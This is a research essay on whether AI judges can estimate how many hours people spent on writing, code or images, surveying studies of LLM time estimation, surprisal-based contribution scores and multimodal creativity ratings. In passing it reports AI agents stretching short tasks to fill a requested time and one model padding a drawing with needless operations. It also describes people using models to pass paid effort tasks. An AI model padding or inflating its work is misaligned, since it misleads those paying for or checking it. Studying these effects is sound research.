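Some effort doesn't show in the finished work. In an experiment in *Work More, Then Feel More*, participants wrote advertising slogans under either a high-effort or a low-effort condition. Those in the high-effort condition rated their own slogans higher, at 4.84 on average against 3.95. But when 24 independent judges rated all 35 slogans on a seven-point scale, the averages for the two conditions were 2.54 and 2.48, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the extra effort didn't improve the slogans in any way the judges could notice, an AI judge would probably struggle to detect it too.

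Telling the audience about the process doesn't fully close the gap. For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025) held an online exhibition of images made with DALL-E 3, an image generator, and paid $25 for each of the ten best. Participants spent an average of just under six minutes making and choosing an image. About a third generated only one image, and 31 of the 264 generated ten or more. The researchers then asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that the creator had put in effort.

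Creators rated their own effort 0.75 points higher than outsiders who hadn't used the generator rated it. The outsiders could see the creator's prompts, every image the creator had generated, and how long the process had taken, so the disagreement can't come from missing information about time spent. It may come from different ideas of what counts as effort, which Lima and colleagues deliberately left undefined. Experience with the tool might also matter, because outsiders who had first made an image of their own rated creators' effort somewhat higher than the other outsiders did, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

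This suggests that a payment scheme should ask the judge to estimate hours instead of giving a general effort score. Two people who agree that someone spent six minutes on an image can still disagree about whether six minutes of prompting is a lot of effort. Asking the creators instead would introduce bias. They scored their own images 1.7 to 2 points higher than other people did on the 11-point quality scale that decided the prizes.

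### The effort heuristic

People also use effort to judge quality, so a work seems better to them if they think its maker worked harder on it. Psychologists call this rule of thumb the effort heuristic. The name comes from *The effort heuristic* (Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues, 2004), which describes experiments with a poem, paintings and medieval-style armour. In the poem experiment, as Big Think describes it, half of the participants heard that the poem had taken 4 hours to write and the other half heard 18. The second group rated it more highly and put a higher price on it.

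The finding has held up only partly. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments with online participants. They replicated the painting result but not, at first, the poem result. A revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results.

The heuristic also depends on what people believe about art. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. They found that participants' inferences from the same information about effort were highly malleable. Someone who believes good art takes talent may see long hours as a sign that the artist had little talent.

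Participants in these experiments judged a work's quality believing they knew how many hours it took. An AI effort judge has to do the reverse and estimate the hours from the quality. The effort heuristic doesn't show that people can do this accurately. It does explain why sellers would want to exaggerate their hours even when they aren't paid by the hour, since a painting may sell for more if buyers believe it took a long time to make.

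Sultana and colleagues looked for the same preference in comparisons with AI. In their survey, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made work, though nobody had to spend any money. Respondents imagined two similar works, one by a human with visible effort and one by an AI with no process to show, so the result can't separate a premium for effort from a premium for human authorship. The survey also reports percentages for process videos and other signs of effort. Respondents could tick several signs, and these figures appear to be shares of all the ticks, not of the people.

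The survey's most relevant finding for payment schemes is that signs of effort also improved people's opinions of AI-generated work. Sultana and colleagues describe this as a moderate increase but give no figure. They also call the influence of effort cues statistically significant, although they describe calculating only percentages, averages and standard deviations. The result is plausible given the painting experiments, but it needs a proper test in which one group sees an AI-generated image with a process video and another group sees the same image without one. If it holds up, audiences respond to signs of effort even when a work isn't made by hand, and a person could show effort without making the work by hand.

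### Tasks that were supposed to require effort

Effort is hard to judge from pictures because so much else goes into them. The standard tasks of experimental economics are much simpler. *Artificial Effort* tested whether 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could do eight of these tasks. Each model received a screenshot of the task and made 20 attempts, and only exactly correct answers counted.

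| Task | Average accuracy of the 23 models |
|---|---|
| Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Find the pair of numbers in a grid that adds up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decode a string using a table of letters and digits | 94.1% |
| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Transcribe distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copy a string of special characters and spaces | 37.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
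| Complete a 6 × 6 Sudoku | 25.0% |

The three tasks at the bottom are hard for the average model, but a cheat can pick a better one. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 85% on counting zeros and 75% on copying strings, and GPT-5.2 got 85% on Sudoku. Someone who picked the best model for each task would average 93.1% over all eight. The newest models in the test came out in March 2026, and newer versions generally did better than older ones, so these tasks are probably easier for AI now. The test also counted an answer as wrong if it took more than two minutes or about 2,000 tokens (pieces of text), including the model's reasoning, which may have lowered the Sudoku scores.

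Cheating is profitable with any of the models. At 25 cents per correct answer, a participant could earn at most $5 from 20 attempts. After paying for the model, they would keep $2.66 to $3.92 on average, depending on the model, for little more work than taking screenshots and copying answers.

An illustration may contain merged fingers or some other sign of its origin, but a correct sum contains no such sign. The sum of 412, 87 and 230 is 729 whoever adds it up, so even a very good judge could not infer the effort from the answer. A long series of answers might reveal more. People improve with practice and then tire, while a model's accuracy stays flat from the first attempt to the last. People also tend to work harder for money, whereas the models averaged between 68% and 69% whether or not the prompt offered them a bonus. Both checks need a record of many attempts, which is closer to watching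 someone work than to judging a finished product.

### Measuring the human share of a text

For writing, there is a more exact way to ask what a finished work reveals. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a text. Predictable text has low surprisal and unusual text has high surprisal. If x is what the person typed in and y is the finished text, the human contribution is

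φ = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

Here I(y) is the surprisal of the text on its own, and I(y|x) is its surprisal given the person's input. Their difference is the information the input and output share. Suppose a text has a surprisal of 1,000 on its own. If a short prompt lowers this to 900, the human contribution is 0.1. If the person instead pasted in a full draft for polishing, the surprisal might fall to 100, for a contribution of 0.9.

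The measure agrees well with people's intuitions. The researchers gave three annotators 1,500 pairs of texts with the inputs behind them and asked which text in each pair had more human contribution. The majority answer matched the measure 95.93% of the time, but the researchers had only included pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so the annotators never saw the closest cases. The measure also works when the model that calculates the probabilities isn't the one that wrote the text, so it can be used on text from the many commercial chatbots that don't release their probabilities.

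A platform with only the finished text doesn't know x. The same paragraph could come from a three-word prompt, or from a person who wrote all of it and asked the model to repeat it back. The researchers therefore estimate the minimum contribution that could plausibly have led to the text. They assume that a text shouldn't be too surprising given the input that really produced it, and for the model Llama-3 they set the limit at about 0.55 per token. With s as the text's average surprisal per token, the minimum works out as

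minimum φ = 1 − 0.55/s

A text with an average surprisal of 1.1 gets a minimum contribution of 0.5, and one with 2.2 gets 0.75. If the average surprisal is below 0.55, the result is negative, which the researchers interpret as little or no necessary contribution. This version matched the annotators 92.87% of the time.

Under the formula, the text-only estimate for a given model depends only on how predictable the text is. It is essentially an AI-text detector with a more informative scale. On four collections of human and AI-generated texts, a randomly chosen human text scored higher than a randomly chosen AI text 96% to 99% of the time. But plain, conventional prose will get a low minimum even if someone worked hard on it, because a model could have produced something similar from a short prompt.

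Even when the input is known, the measure doesn't track effort, because it counts whatever the person typed or pasted as their input, regardless of how they came by it. In one real conversation from the paper, a user pasted in a story about a student at a college for monsters and asked for a version in the second person. The measured contribution was 0.929, and it would have been the same whether the user had spent a month writing the story or ten seconds copying it from a website.

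The score can also change while the person's work stays about the same. When the researchers kept the same prompts but raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, the measured contribution generally fell. Asking for a longer article from the same title also lowered it. The text-only estimate often rose when a follow-up prompt, which takes a few seconds to type, told the model to correct its own fabricated details.

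These results make sense for a measure of information, because a longer article from the same title contains a smaller share of the person's ideas. But the measure doesn't track time spent, so a platform that paid by it would pay less for the longer article even if its author had spent just as long on the title. The method also covers only text so far. The researchers expect images to be harder, because the person's input is in words and the output is in pixels, and they leave that problem to future work.

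## How accurately do language models estimate human working time?

Few people who draw or write for a living keep a record of their hours, but software developers often do. They split their work into small tasks, describe each one in writing and sometimes log the time it took. The best-documented tests of AI time estimates therefore all concern software. One comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, one from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Epoch AI. These tests differ in the material they gave the models and in what they compared the estimates with, so their results are easy to misread.

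### Tickets with recorded hours

Of the three studies, only Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used recorded hours. It drew 1,000 tasks from JIRA, a program software teams use to list their work. Each task, or ticket, came with the developers' own estimate and the time they eventually logged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only the ticket's title and description, with instructions to reply with a number of hours and no explanation.

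| Source of the estimate | Rank correlation with recorded hours | Log correlation with recorded hours |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten tickets with their true hours | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. That is a fair description of how well Claude ranks the tasks by length, but less so of how well it estimates the hours. The developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in log hours and Claude's for about 21%, based on the squared log correlations.

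Claude had much less information than the developers, who knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took. A ticket such as "fix the login error" could mean ten minutes' work or three days'. Claude's estimates were also compressed into a narrower range than the actual times, and Claude overestimated more often than the developers did. As with pictures, some compression would probably remain however good the model was, because a ticket contains only part of the information that determines how long the work takes.

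Ten worked examples didn't fix this. The log correlation rose by 0.02, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size, and the rank correlation fell by 0.05. Perhaps the examples helped Claude estimate the length of very short and very long tasks, but not rank the ones in between. A newer model might help more. Sonnet 4.5's estimates correlated better with the recorded hours than Sonnet 4's, and models have improved considerably since.

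Anthropic also checked whether the wording of the prompt affects the estimates. It had Claude estimate the unaided time for the tasks in 1,800 conversations, using several descriptions of the imagined worker, such as "skilled professional" or "employee with appropriate skills". Estimates from different wordings had log correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. Claude's estimates therefore agreed with each other far more closely than with measured working times, although the two checks used different tasks.

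The study's main results come from 100,000 other conversations. Claude estimated that the tasks in them would take people about 90 minutes on average without AI. The ticket test supports that figure only indirectly. For the conversations, Claude received the whole exchange and wrote a few sentences of reasoning before giving its estimate. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no real-world data to check those estimates against.

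### Coding sessions compared with people's estimates

In February 2026, METR published a test in which the judge received shortened transcripts of the work rather than only a title and description. The 5,305 transcripts came from seven of METR's technical staff, who had been working with Claude Code, an AI agent that reads and edits code on a user's instructions. GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising the agent's actions, but left the code changes intact. GPT-5 then read the result and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed without AI.

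GPT-5 was instructed to assign zero minutes to anything the user rejected or abandoned, and to time spent setting up the agent. Fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced also counted as zero, because an experienced engineer wouldn't have made those mistakes.

Nobody had done the same tasks without AI, so METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own sessions, and one estimated another eight from the resulting code changes and task descriptions. The log correlation between the judge's estimates and the human estimates was 0.83. The judge's estimate was typically within a factor of two to three of the human estimate, and usually higher.

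The 0.83 doesn't show that METR's judge estimates better than Anthropic's developers, although METR mentions it alongside their 0.67 and Claude's 0.46. The developers were predicting the measured time for work they hadn't yet done. The judge was predicting a colleague's estimate for work it could already see, and that estimate could also be wrong.

To see roughly how much this matters, suppose the METR staff's estimates were as good as the JIRA developers', with a log correlation of 0.67 with the true hours. If the judge had no information about the true hours beyond what those estimates contained, its own log correlation with the true hours would be 0.83 × 0.67, or about 0.56. But the judge might have had other information or made the same mistakes as the staff. Given only the two correlations, its log correlation with the true hours could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.97.

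The sample is also small, at 34 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.83 would run from about 0.68 to 0.91, but they weren't fully independent, because a handful of people supplied all of them.

METR gives several reasons why its judge's estimates tended to be too high. The judge usually counted a task as successful if the user quit without complaining. It looked at each session separately, so it could credit the same work twice if a user started again after a failure. The staff also specialised in the tasks they did, and probably worked faster than the generic engineer in the prompt.

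But some of the gap could come from the human estimates being too low. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a collection of realistic financial tasks for testing AI agents, offers a comparison from outside software. An expert expected its tasks to take 12.5 hours on average, but the analysts who did them took more than 18. Following someone else's scoring guide slowed the analysts down, so the expert may have been right about analysts working in their usual way. Still, if METR's staff underestimated by the same proportion, a judge whose estimates were 44% higher than theirs would have been correct.

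### Three models and no recorded hours

Epoch AI adapted METR's method to finished code. Its Codex study covers 7,524 changes that engineers merged between April 2025 and June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated how many hours every change would have taken a person working unaided, and Epoch AI used the middle of the three estimates.

The models agreed closely on which changes took longer, with log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but for the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. At $20 an hour, estimates of 4 and 10 hours for the same change would lead to payments of $80 and $200.

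More reasoning and fuller access to the code had little effect on the models' estimates. On 20 randomly chosen changes, a high reasoning-effort setting altered the median estimate by about 10%. Epoch AI then also gave the models the complete code change instead of a sample, along with tools for reading files, and the typical estimate didn't change. The sample is small, but this is what one would expect if the models had already found most of the evidence of working time in the code.

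A constant error in scale matters less for Epoch AI's question of whether engineers' daily output has grown. The share of working days estimated at 24 unaided hours or more rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If every estimate were half the true figure, the same threshold would correspond to an estimate of 12 hours, and the share of days at or above that level also rose, from 7.1% to 25.1%. The trend would be more doubtful if the error had grown over time, for instance because AI tools had begun to write longer code for the same job and the judges' estimates rose with the length.

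The judges also made mistakes that more careful reading would not have prevented. Some changes contained code that engineers had written elsewhere and brought in all at once, such as the first version of Codex in the programming language Rust. Others restored code that the team had merged earlier and then removed. The prompt told the judges to allow little time for copied or generated code, but each judge received one change at a time, and nothing in these changes showed where the code came from. Epoch AI excluded these changes using a rule based on their titles.

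The rule caught only six changes, and the trend was the same with or without them. It worked because the engineers had no reason to hide these changes and labelled them openly. Someone paid by the estimated hour would have an incentive to leave them unlabelled, and the judge's estimate would then include every hour the original authors had spent.

### A larger test, with errors in the other direction

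Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how many hours of human work the company's coding agent, Devin, replaces. Cognition has a commercial interest in the result. It asked 126 users how long 258 completed sessions would have taken them without Devin. It used 25 of the sessions to develop the model's instructions and the other 233 to test its estimates.

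The log correlation was 0.74, and about half the estimates were within a factor of two of what the user said. As in METR's test, these are comparisons with people's estimates. The users also knew they were talking to Cognition, which may have affected their answers.

Before correction, Cognition's judge underestimated working time by about half, whereas METR's mostly overestimated it. The instructions probably explain some of the difference. Cognition's judge counted only the work that the user hadn't already specified, so when a request included a complete plan, it counted the time needed to carry out the plan but not the time needed to make it. It also assumed that the hypothetical engineer already had all the necessary expertise. A correction factor is easy to calculate once there are human estimates to compare with, but multiplying METR's figures by Cognition's factor of roughly 2.1 would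 have made them less accurate.

Cognition also tested how the judge's accuracy depended on the information it received. The number of lines changed accounted for 27% of the variation in the users' log estimates. A judge that received only the agent's code edits did better than the line count, but worse than the full judge, which also received the user's messages and a record of everything the agent did. The full judge accounted for 54% of the variation on the whole test set. The edits don't show all the work, since a two-line fix can follow hours of searching for the fault. Estimates are therefore likely to be less accurate on a platform that receives only finished files.

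Two further tests gave the judge only a task description, not the finished work. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long an expert would need, with examples in the prompt to show the range of difficulty. One set of tasks was SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems that human annotators had sorted into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. Both models gave estimates so close together that the longer bands were hard to tell apart.

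The other set was Cybench, a collection of challenges from hacking competitions whose organisers had recorded real solving times. The models ranked the challenges by solving time broadly correctly, but their estimates were consistently too high. Some of this apparent error may come from the comparison, because the recorded time is that of the first solver, and an ordinary expert should take longer.

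Liu and colleagues got much closer to the actual working time without asking a model to estimate it. They inferred each task's difficulty from which AI models succeeded at it, then converted difficulty into hours using tasks with known human times. On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and double the recorded time. The method needs a task that many models can attempt and a way to check whether they succeeded, so it would be hard to apply to a finished poem.

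### The objection that the data are too poor

*Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research*, a blog post, argues that language models are very unlikely to give meaningful estimates because they have had almost no suitable training data. Such data would include a description of the task, the program's prior state, the actual time taken, and the skills of the people who did the work. Public collections contain tens of thousands of tasks, which is tiny compared with the source code that models learn from. Recorded times are especially scarce, and the post identifies no collection with all four items.

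Researchers often use human estimates instead. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests how well models predict story points in 16 software projects. Story points are unitless scores that a team gives tasks to show their relative size. A model that predicted them perfectly would match the team's expectations, including the mistaken ones.

There is some evidence that the estimates are meaningful. Claude's estimates had a log correlation of 0.46 with recorded hours, even though the model had only a title and a description to work from. But the evidence is weak overall, since METR and Cognition had only people's opinions to compare estimates with, and Epoch AI had nothing.

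According to the same post, about a third of human estimates for tasks of a few hours are accurate, two thirds are within a factor of two, and 95% are within a factor of four. Cognition's judge, which was measured against what users said, was within a factor of two about half the time. If these figures are typical, human accuracy is a low standard, and the judge hadn't reached it.

Better data may also be getting harder to collect. METR (2026) reports that more software developers now decline to take part in its experiments because they don't want to work without AI, so their unaided times are missing from the results. METR also considers its measurements of the time spent on each task unreliable for developers who run several AI agents at once.

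*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) recruited 20 people to do long office tasks without a language model and recorded how long they took. The tasks are meant for testing AI agents, but the times could also be used to test an AI judge's estimates outside software. At least two people did each task, and the official time is the average of the two shortest valid times, so a test would have to allow for official times that can be shorter than the overall average. If three people took 3, 4 and 8 hours, the official time would be 3.5 hours, and a judge that correctly gave the average of 5 hours would look 43% too high.

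METR defends its estimates as good enough to tell apart people whom AI makes 1, 10 or 100 times faster. This seems right. If a judge can be wrong by a factor of three either way, an estimate of 1 hour means the job took between 20 minutes and 3 hours, and an estimate of 10 hours means it took between 3 hours 20 minutes and 30 hours, so the ranges don't overlap. But for estimates of 2 and 4 hours, the ranges are 40 minutes to 6 hours and 1 hour 20 minutes to 12 hours, so the job with the higher estimate could have taken less time.

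Estimates that could be off by a factor of three in either direction are precise enough for some uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the tasks that researchers give to AI agents into broad bands by estimated human time, then tracks how often the agents succeed in each band. Setting pay requires much more precision. At $20 an hour, the fair price for a job estimated at 10 hours could be anything from $67 to $600.

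### Unaided hours and the hours someone worked

Even a perfect estimate of how long work takes without AI would be a poor guide to how long an AI-assisted author spent on it. METR divided its judge's estimates of unaided time by the time its staff had spent on the same work, and got ratios from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. At those ratios, work that takes 13 hours unaided would have taken the first person almost 9 hours and the second person one hour. The ratios depend on the judge's estimates and are probably too high, but the difference between the two people is large even for a judge that can be wrong by a factor of three.

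METR calculated its staff's working time from message timestamps rather than asking the judge to estimate it, counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. This method misses most of a half hour spent thinking between messages, but it is based on a record of when the person was active. Anthropic had Claude estimate from the conversation how many minutes the user spent, including time reading the answers and, where relevant, trying out the code elsewhere. Anthropic had no measured times to check Claude's estimates against, and its figure of about an 80% reduction in task time from using AI depends on those estimates.

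An experiment with AI agents suggests that such estimates depend on a record of time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, measured how long agents worked on various tasks and asked them afterwards how long they had taken. When the researchers removed the time information from the transcripts, the typical error grew fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Claude Fable 5.1. Most of the increase came from short questions on which the agents had stretched out their work to fill a requested time. The answer to a short question looks much the same whether it took two minutes or twenty, so without timestamps the agents had little evidence of how long they had worked.

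## How well do multimodal models judge images and drawings?

Searches of arXiv, where much AI research first appears, found no study that asked a multimodal model how many hours an image, drawing or video took to make and compared the answer with the maker's recorded time, though one may exist elsewhere. Researchers testing models on code could compare the estimates with logged hours or with what engineers believed. Almog and colleagues had GPT-4o grade how "effortful" captions were, but not the images themselves. The nearest evidence comes from tests of whether models and people agree on how creative a picture is.

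### Agreement about creativity

Orwig and Beaty (2026), in *How LLMs See Creativity*, asked six multimodal models to rate pictures for creativity from 1 to 5. The models saw one picture at a time, with a short instruction and no example ratings. One set was 992 images that DALL-E 3 had generated from participants' words, and the other was 1,500 sketches in which people had turned an incomplete shape into a drawing. The table shows how well each model's ratings correlated with existing ratings by trained people. The last row gives the same correlation for edge density, the share of a picture's pixels that lie on a sharp change in brightness, which is a crude measure of detail.

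| | Generated images | Hand-drawn sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Edge density | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Edge density, which a program can calculate without AI, correlated with the human ratings of the sketches more strongly than five of the six models did. To see what the models added, Orwig and Beaty recalculated the correlations while holding edge density constant. They barely changed for the generated images, staying between 0.56 and 0.67, but fell to between 0.17 and 0.56 for the sketches. Gemini 3 Flash, at 0.56, was clearly responding to more than the amount of drawing, while GPT-5.4 Mini, at 0.17, added very little. Newer and larger models may do better.

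On average, the models scored the generated images higher than people did and the sketches lower. People gave the generated images an average of 2.39, while the models' averages ranged from 2.67 to 3.63. For the sketches, the human average was 2.95 and the models' averages ranged from 1.79 to 2.19. The human raters had different instructions for the two sets, so their averages aren't strictly comparable. Still, every model gave the generated images a higher average than the hand-drawn sketches, so a platform that paid by these scores would pay more for the images from DALL-E 3.

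Model ratings correlated most strongly with human ratings for the 82 sketches whose subject people couldn't agree on (0.55), compared with sketches whose subject the model identified correctly (0.49) or incorrectly (0.43). Orwig and Beaty suggest that when the subject is unclear, people and models both rely more on visible features such as composition and detail. That is plausible, but the difference could also be chance, because with 82 drawings the 95% confidence interval around 0.55 runs from about 0.38 to 0.69. For a third of these drawings, the model named a specific object without any qualification, so a confident answer about a picture isn't good evidence that the picture supports it.

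These last figures come from three models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. Writing it out didn't bring their ratings closer to the human ones (the largest gain in correlation was 0.012 and the largest loss 0.075), but the reasoning gives some idea of what goes into a rating. Another model, given only the reasoning with all digits removed, predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.82. For generated images, about 33% of the sentences discussed originality and 12% visual quality. For sketches, 38% described what was in the picture and only 3% discussed quality. The more a model wrote about quality, the more its rating tended to exceed the human one, especially for generated images. The researchers had no category for time or labour, so their analysis can't show whether the models factored in how long a picture took.

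### Different criteria and different communities

A model that agrees well with people on one criterion may not agree well on another. In *Leveraging Large Models for Evaluating Novel Content*, Hou, Kovashka and Li (2025) had 25 people rate each of 100 advertisements. The ratings of a small open model, InternVL2-8B, had a correlation with the average human rating of 0.72 for creativity, 0.82 for originality, and 0.78 for atypicality, meaning whether an advertisement combines things that don't usually go together. On another 300 advertisements, the correlation for atypicality was only 0.23. Hou and colleagues attribute this to having just three raters per advertisement, so that one unusual opinion could shift the result.

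The models also predicted how much people would disagree about each advertisement. This matters to a payer because a score is a weak basis for payment if people can't agree on it. The predictions were nearly useless, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.24. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

*CreBench* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides creativity into 12 criteria, five of which concern the process of drawing, such as how much a student planned beforehand. The material included logs of the students' drawing sessions. GPT-4V's agreement with experts averaged 45% on the process criteria, 28% on the finished drawings and 15% on the ideas behind them. This is mildly encouraging for judging effort from a record of the work, though the experts may have given most students similar process scores, which would make those scores easier to match.

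The differences between communities can be larger still. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) generated 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, set in five African communities. Members of each community and five multimodal models used the same guide to score, from 0 to 100, how well the stories fitted the community's culture. The models' scores had correlations with the community's scores of 0.82 to 0.89 for the Luo stories, but only 0.26 to 0.40 for the AmaXhosa stories, and none of the AmaXhosa correlations was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Disagreement among the human raters probably doesn't explain the gap, because the Luo and AmaXhosa raters agreed among themselves about equally well.

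The models scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points above the community's average of 24.5. A platform that had tested its model only on Luo stories would have missed both problems.

### Opinions and facts

All of these tests compare a model's rating of a picture with people's ratings of the same picture. This makes sense for creativity, because the Consensual Assessment Technique, a standard method in psychology, defines a creative product as one that observers see as creative. The human ratings are correct by that definition, and the model is given the same picture as the raters.

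Observers can all be wrong about how long an image took to make, so a model that agreed perfectly with them would be measuring perceived effort. For *Estimating Image Creativity* (Chhetri, Healey and Baghbanijam, 2026), researchers asked participants how they had judged the novelty of a set of images, and wrote the answers into the prompt for an OpenAI model. The answers included whether an image looked familiar and whether it looked real or artificial. Of the three approaches compared, only this one accurately predicted the participants' ratings. The same method applied to effort would closely imitate people's guesses, including their mistakes.

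A creativity or quality score could still help judge effort if it rose with working time, but quality scores barely rose with time among the Hong Kong illustrators who used AI.

### Visible detail as a sign of effort

The most plausible link between creativity scores and effort is elaboration, the amount of detail in a work, which takes time to add by hand. *The ambulatory battery of creativity*, which describes a phone-based drawing test, uses drawing time (28 seconds on average) as its measure of elaboration. *Simple Lines, Big Ideas* (2025) found that drawings with more ink tended to get higher creativity ratings from people, across several kinds of subject. A model's high creativity score for a detailed sketch may therefore give some indication of how long the sketch took.

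Suppose a plain pencil drawing has 600 lines and a detailed one has 6,000. At one line a second, they take 10 and 100 minutes to draw, so a model that judged effort by counting lines would get the ratio right. If a person made both pictures with an image generator, the only extra work for the detailed one might be adding "highly detailed" to the prompt. The model would still estimate that it took 90 minutes longer.

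*Pencils to Pixels* (Nath, del Cuvillo y Schröder and Stevenson, 2025) compared 888 drawings by children and adults with 450 that DALL-E 2 made from the same starting shapes. The AI drawings had the most ink. Two automated scoring tools rated them more creative than the children's or adults' drawings, while two human experts rated them the least creative. In a statistical model of the scores, ink density had about three times as much weight for the tools as for the experts. The tools were vision systems trained on people's drawings, so multimodal language models may not make this mistake to the same degree.

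Language models have shown a similar preference in text. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, collected unusual uses for a shoe or a fork from students and from ChatGPT. Three automatic raters, including ChatGPT, scored ChatGPT's ideas as the most original, while human raters placed them between those of the more creative and less creative students. The automatic raters' preference disappeared when the researchers cut each answer down to its core idea.

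Even a complete record of how much drawing went into a picture can be a poor guide to how creative people find it. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) had 14 AI models draw on a canvas step by step and logged every operation. Across all 2,100 drawings, people tended to rate those with more drawing operations as more creative (rank correlation 0.53). Among drawings by the same model, the correlation averaged only 0.06, so the number of operations mostly reflected which model had made the drawing.

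Claude Opus 5 used an average of 161 operations per drawing and ranked eighth for creativity, while GPT-6 Astra used 47 and ranked first. In one trial, Claude Opus 5 finished drawing a nesting bird early, then spent about 120 more rounds adding rain until it crowded the bird. An AI agent's operations differ from human effort, but a test on people could produce the same misleading overall correlation.

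### The missing experiment

Suppose three handmade pictures took 3, 6 and 12 hours, and three AI-assisted ones took 15 minutes, 30 minutes and an hour. A model that can only detect whether someone used AI estimates 6 hours for each handmade picture and 30 minutes for each AI-assisted one. Across all six pictures, the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and true times is 0.91. Yet if pay were based on these estimates, the person who worked 12 hours would earn the same as the person who worked 3. A direct test of how well models judge effort therefore has to report results separately for work made with and without AI.

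In such a test, illustrators could each make several pictures, some of them randomly assigned to be made with an image generator. Otherwise the more skilled people might all end up in one group. Software would log their working time, excluding breaks. The jobs should range from a few minutes to several days, since the Hong Kong recordings stop at two and a half hours. Experts would rate the pictures without knowing how they were made, and the researchers would pair handmade pictures with AI-assisted ones of similar quality. This prevents a judge from doing well just because one group looks better. Some pictures won't have a counterpart, so the researchers should also report results for the full set.

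The judge would receive only the picture, without a title, metadata or information about tools, and would estimate how many hours the person spent on it. None of the pictures should have appeared online, where a model might have seen them in training next to a caption about how long they took. Working illustrators should answer the same question, to show whether the model does better than a knowledgeable person. The comparison should also include edge density, which did well against the models on sketches.

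Log error and rank correlation within each group would cover most of what a payer needs to know. Log error is the absolute value of the logarithm of the estimated time divided by the true time. An estimate of 6 hours has the same log error for a 3-hour picture as for a 12-hour one, because it is off by a factor of two either way. Log error alone would make the judge in the example look better than it is, because that judge is never off by more than a factor of two but can't rank any two pictures in the same group.

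The experiment wouldn't have to be very expensive. If 100 handmade pictures took an average of 6 hours each and 100 AI-assisted ones took an hour each, the illustrators would work 700 hours, which would cost $14,000 at $20 an hour. With 100 pictures in a group, a rank correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. That is precise enough to tell a useless judge from a good one, but not to compare two similar judges.

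Existing collections are a poor substitute because the phone drawings took about half a minute each and the PainterBench logs record AI agents rather than people. *Painting Many Pasts* (2020) used time-lapse videos of paintings from the web, but the collection is small and noisy, and a sped-up video doesn't necessarily show how many hours it covers.

New recordings could also be used as training data, for instance in the fine-tuning that Wen and colleagues plan for their judge. By fine-tuning a small model on expert ratings, Xue and colleagues raised its overall agreement with experts on creativity from 21% to 66%. Training on recorded hours might bring a similar improvement, but only where a picture contains evidence of the time spent.

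## Which errors enter an AI's effort score, and which can be averaged out?

A judge fine-tuned on recorded hours would still make mistakes. Some of them shrink if the platform asks several times or asks several models, and others don't shrink at all. To tell them apart, it helps to write the judge's estimate as a sum:

log score = a + b · log effort + c · surface features + the judge's own bias + noise

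The score is the judge's estimate in hours, and effort is the hours the person worked. The logarithms are base 10, so adding 0.3 to a log score roughly doubles the estimate. For a perfect judge, b is 1 and every other term is zero. The sizes in the table are invented.

| Term | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Wrong scale | At 0.3, every estimate doubles |
| b | Compression, if b is below 1 | At 0.5, a 16-fold difference in hours becomes a 4-fold one |
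| c | Reward for length and ornament | At 0.3 per unit of log length, a text twice as long gets 23% more hours for the same effort |
| The judge's own bias | Preference for certain styles, or for the judge's own output | At 0.1, work in a favoured style gets 26% more hours |
| Noise | Variation between runs | A change of 0.05 moves the estimate by about 12% |

A judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.5 would estimate 2 hours for a 1-hour job, 4 hours for a 4-hour job and 8 hours for a 16-hour job. Fitting the model to a real judge requires works whose actual hours are known, so most of the evidence on these faults comes from judges that rate quality instead of effort. That evidence shows that the faults exist, but not how large they would be in hours.

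### Scale and the wording of the prompt

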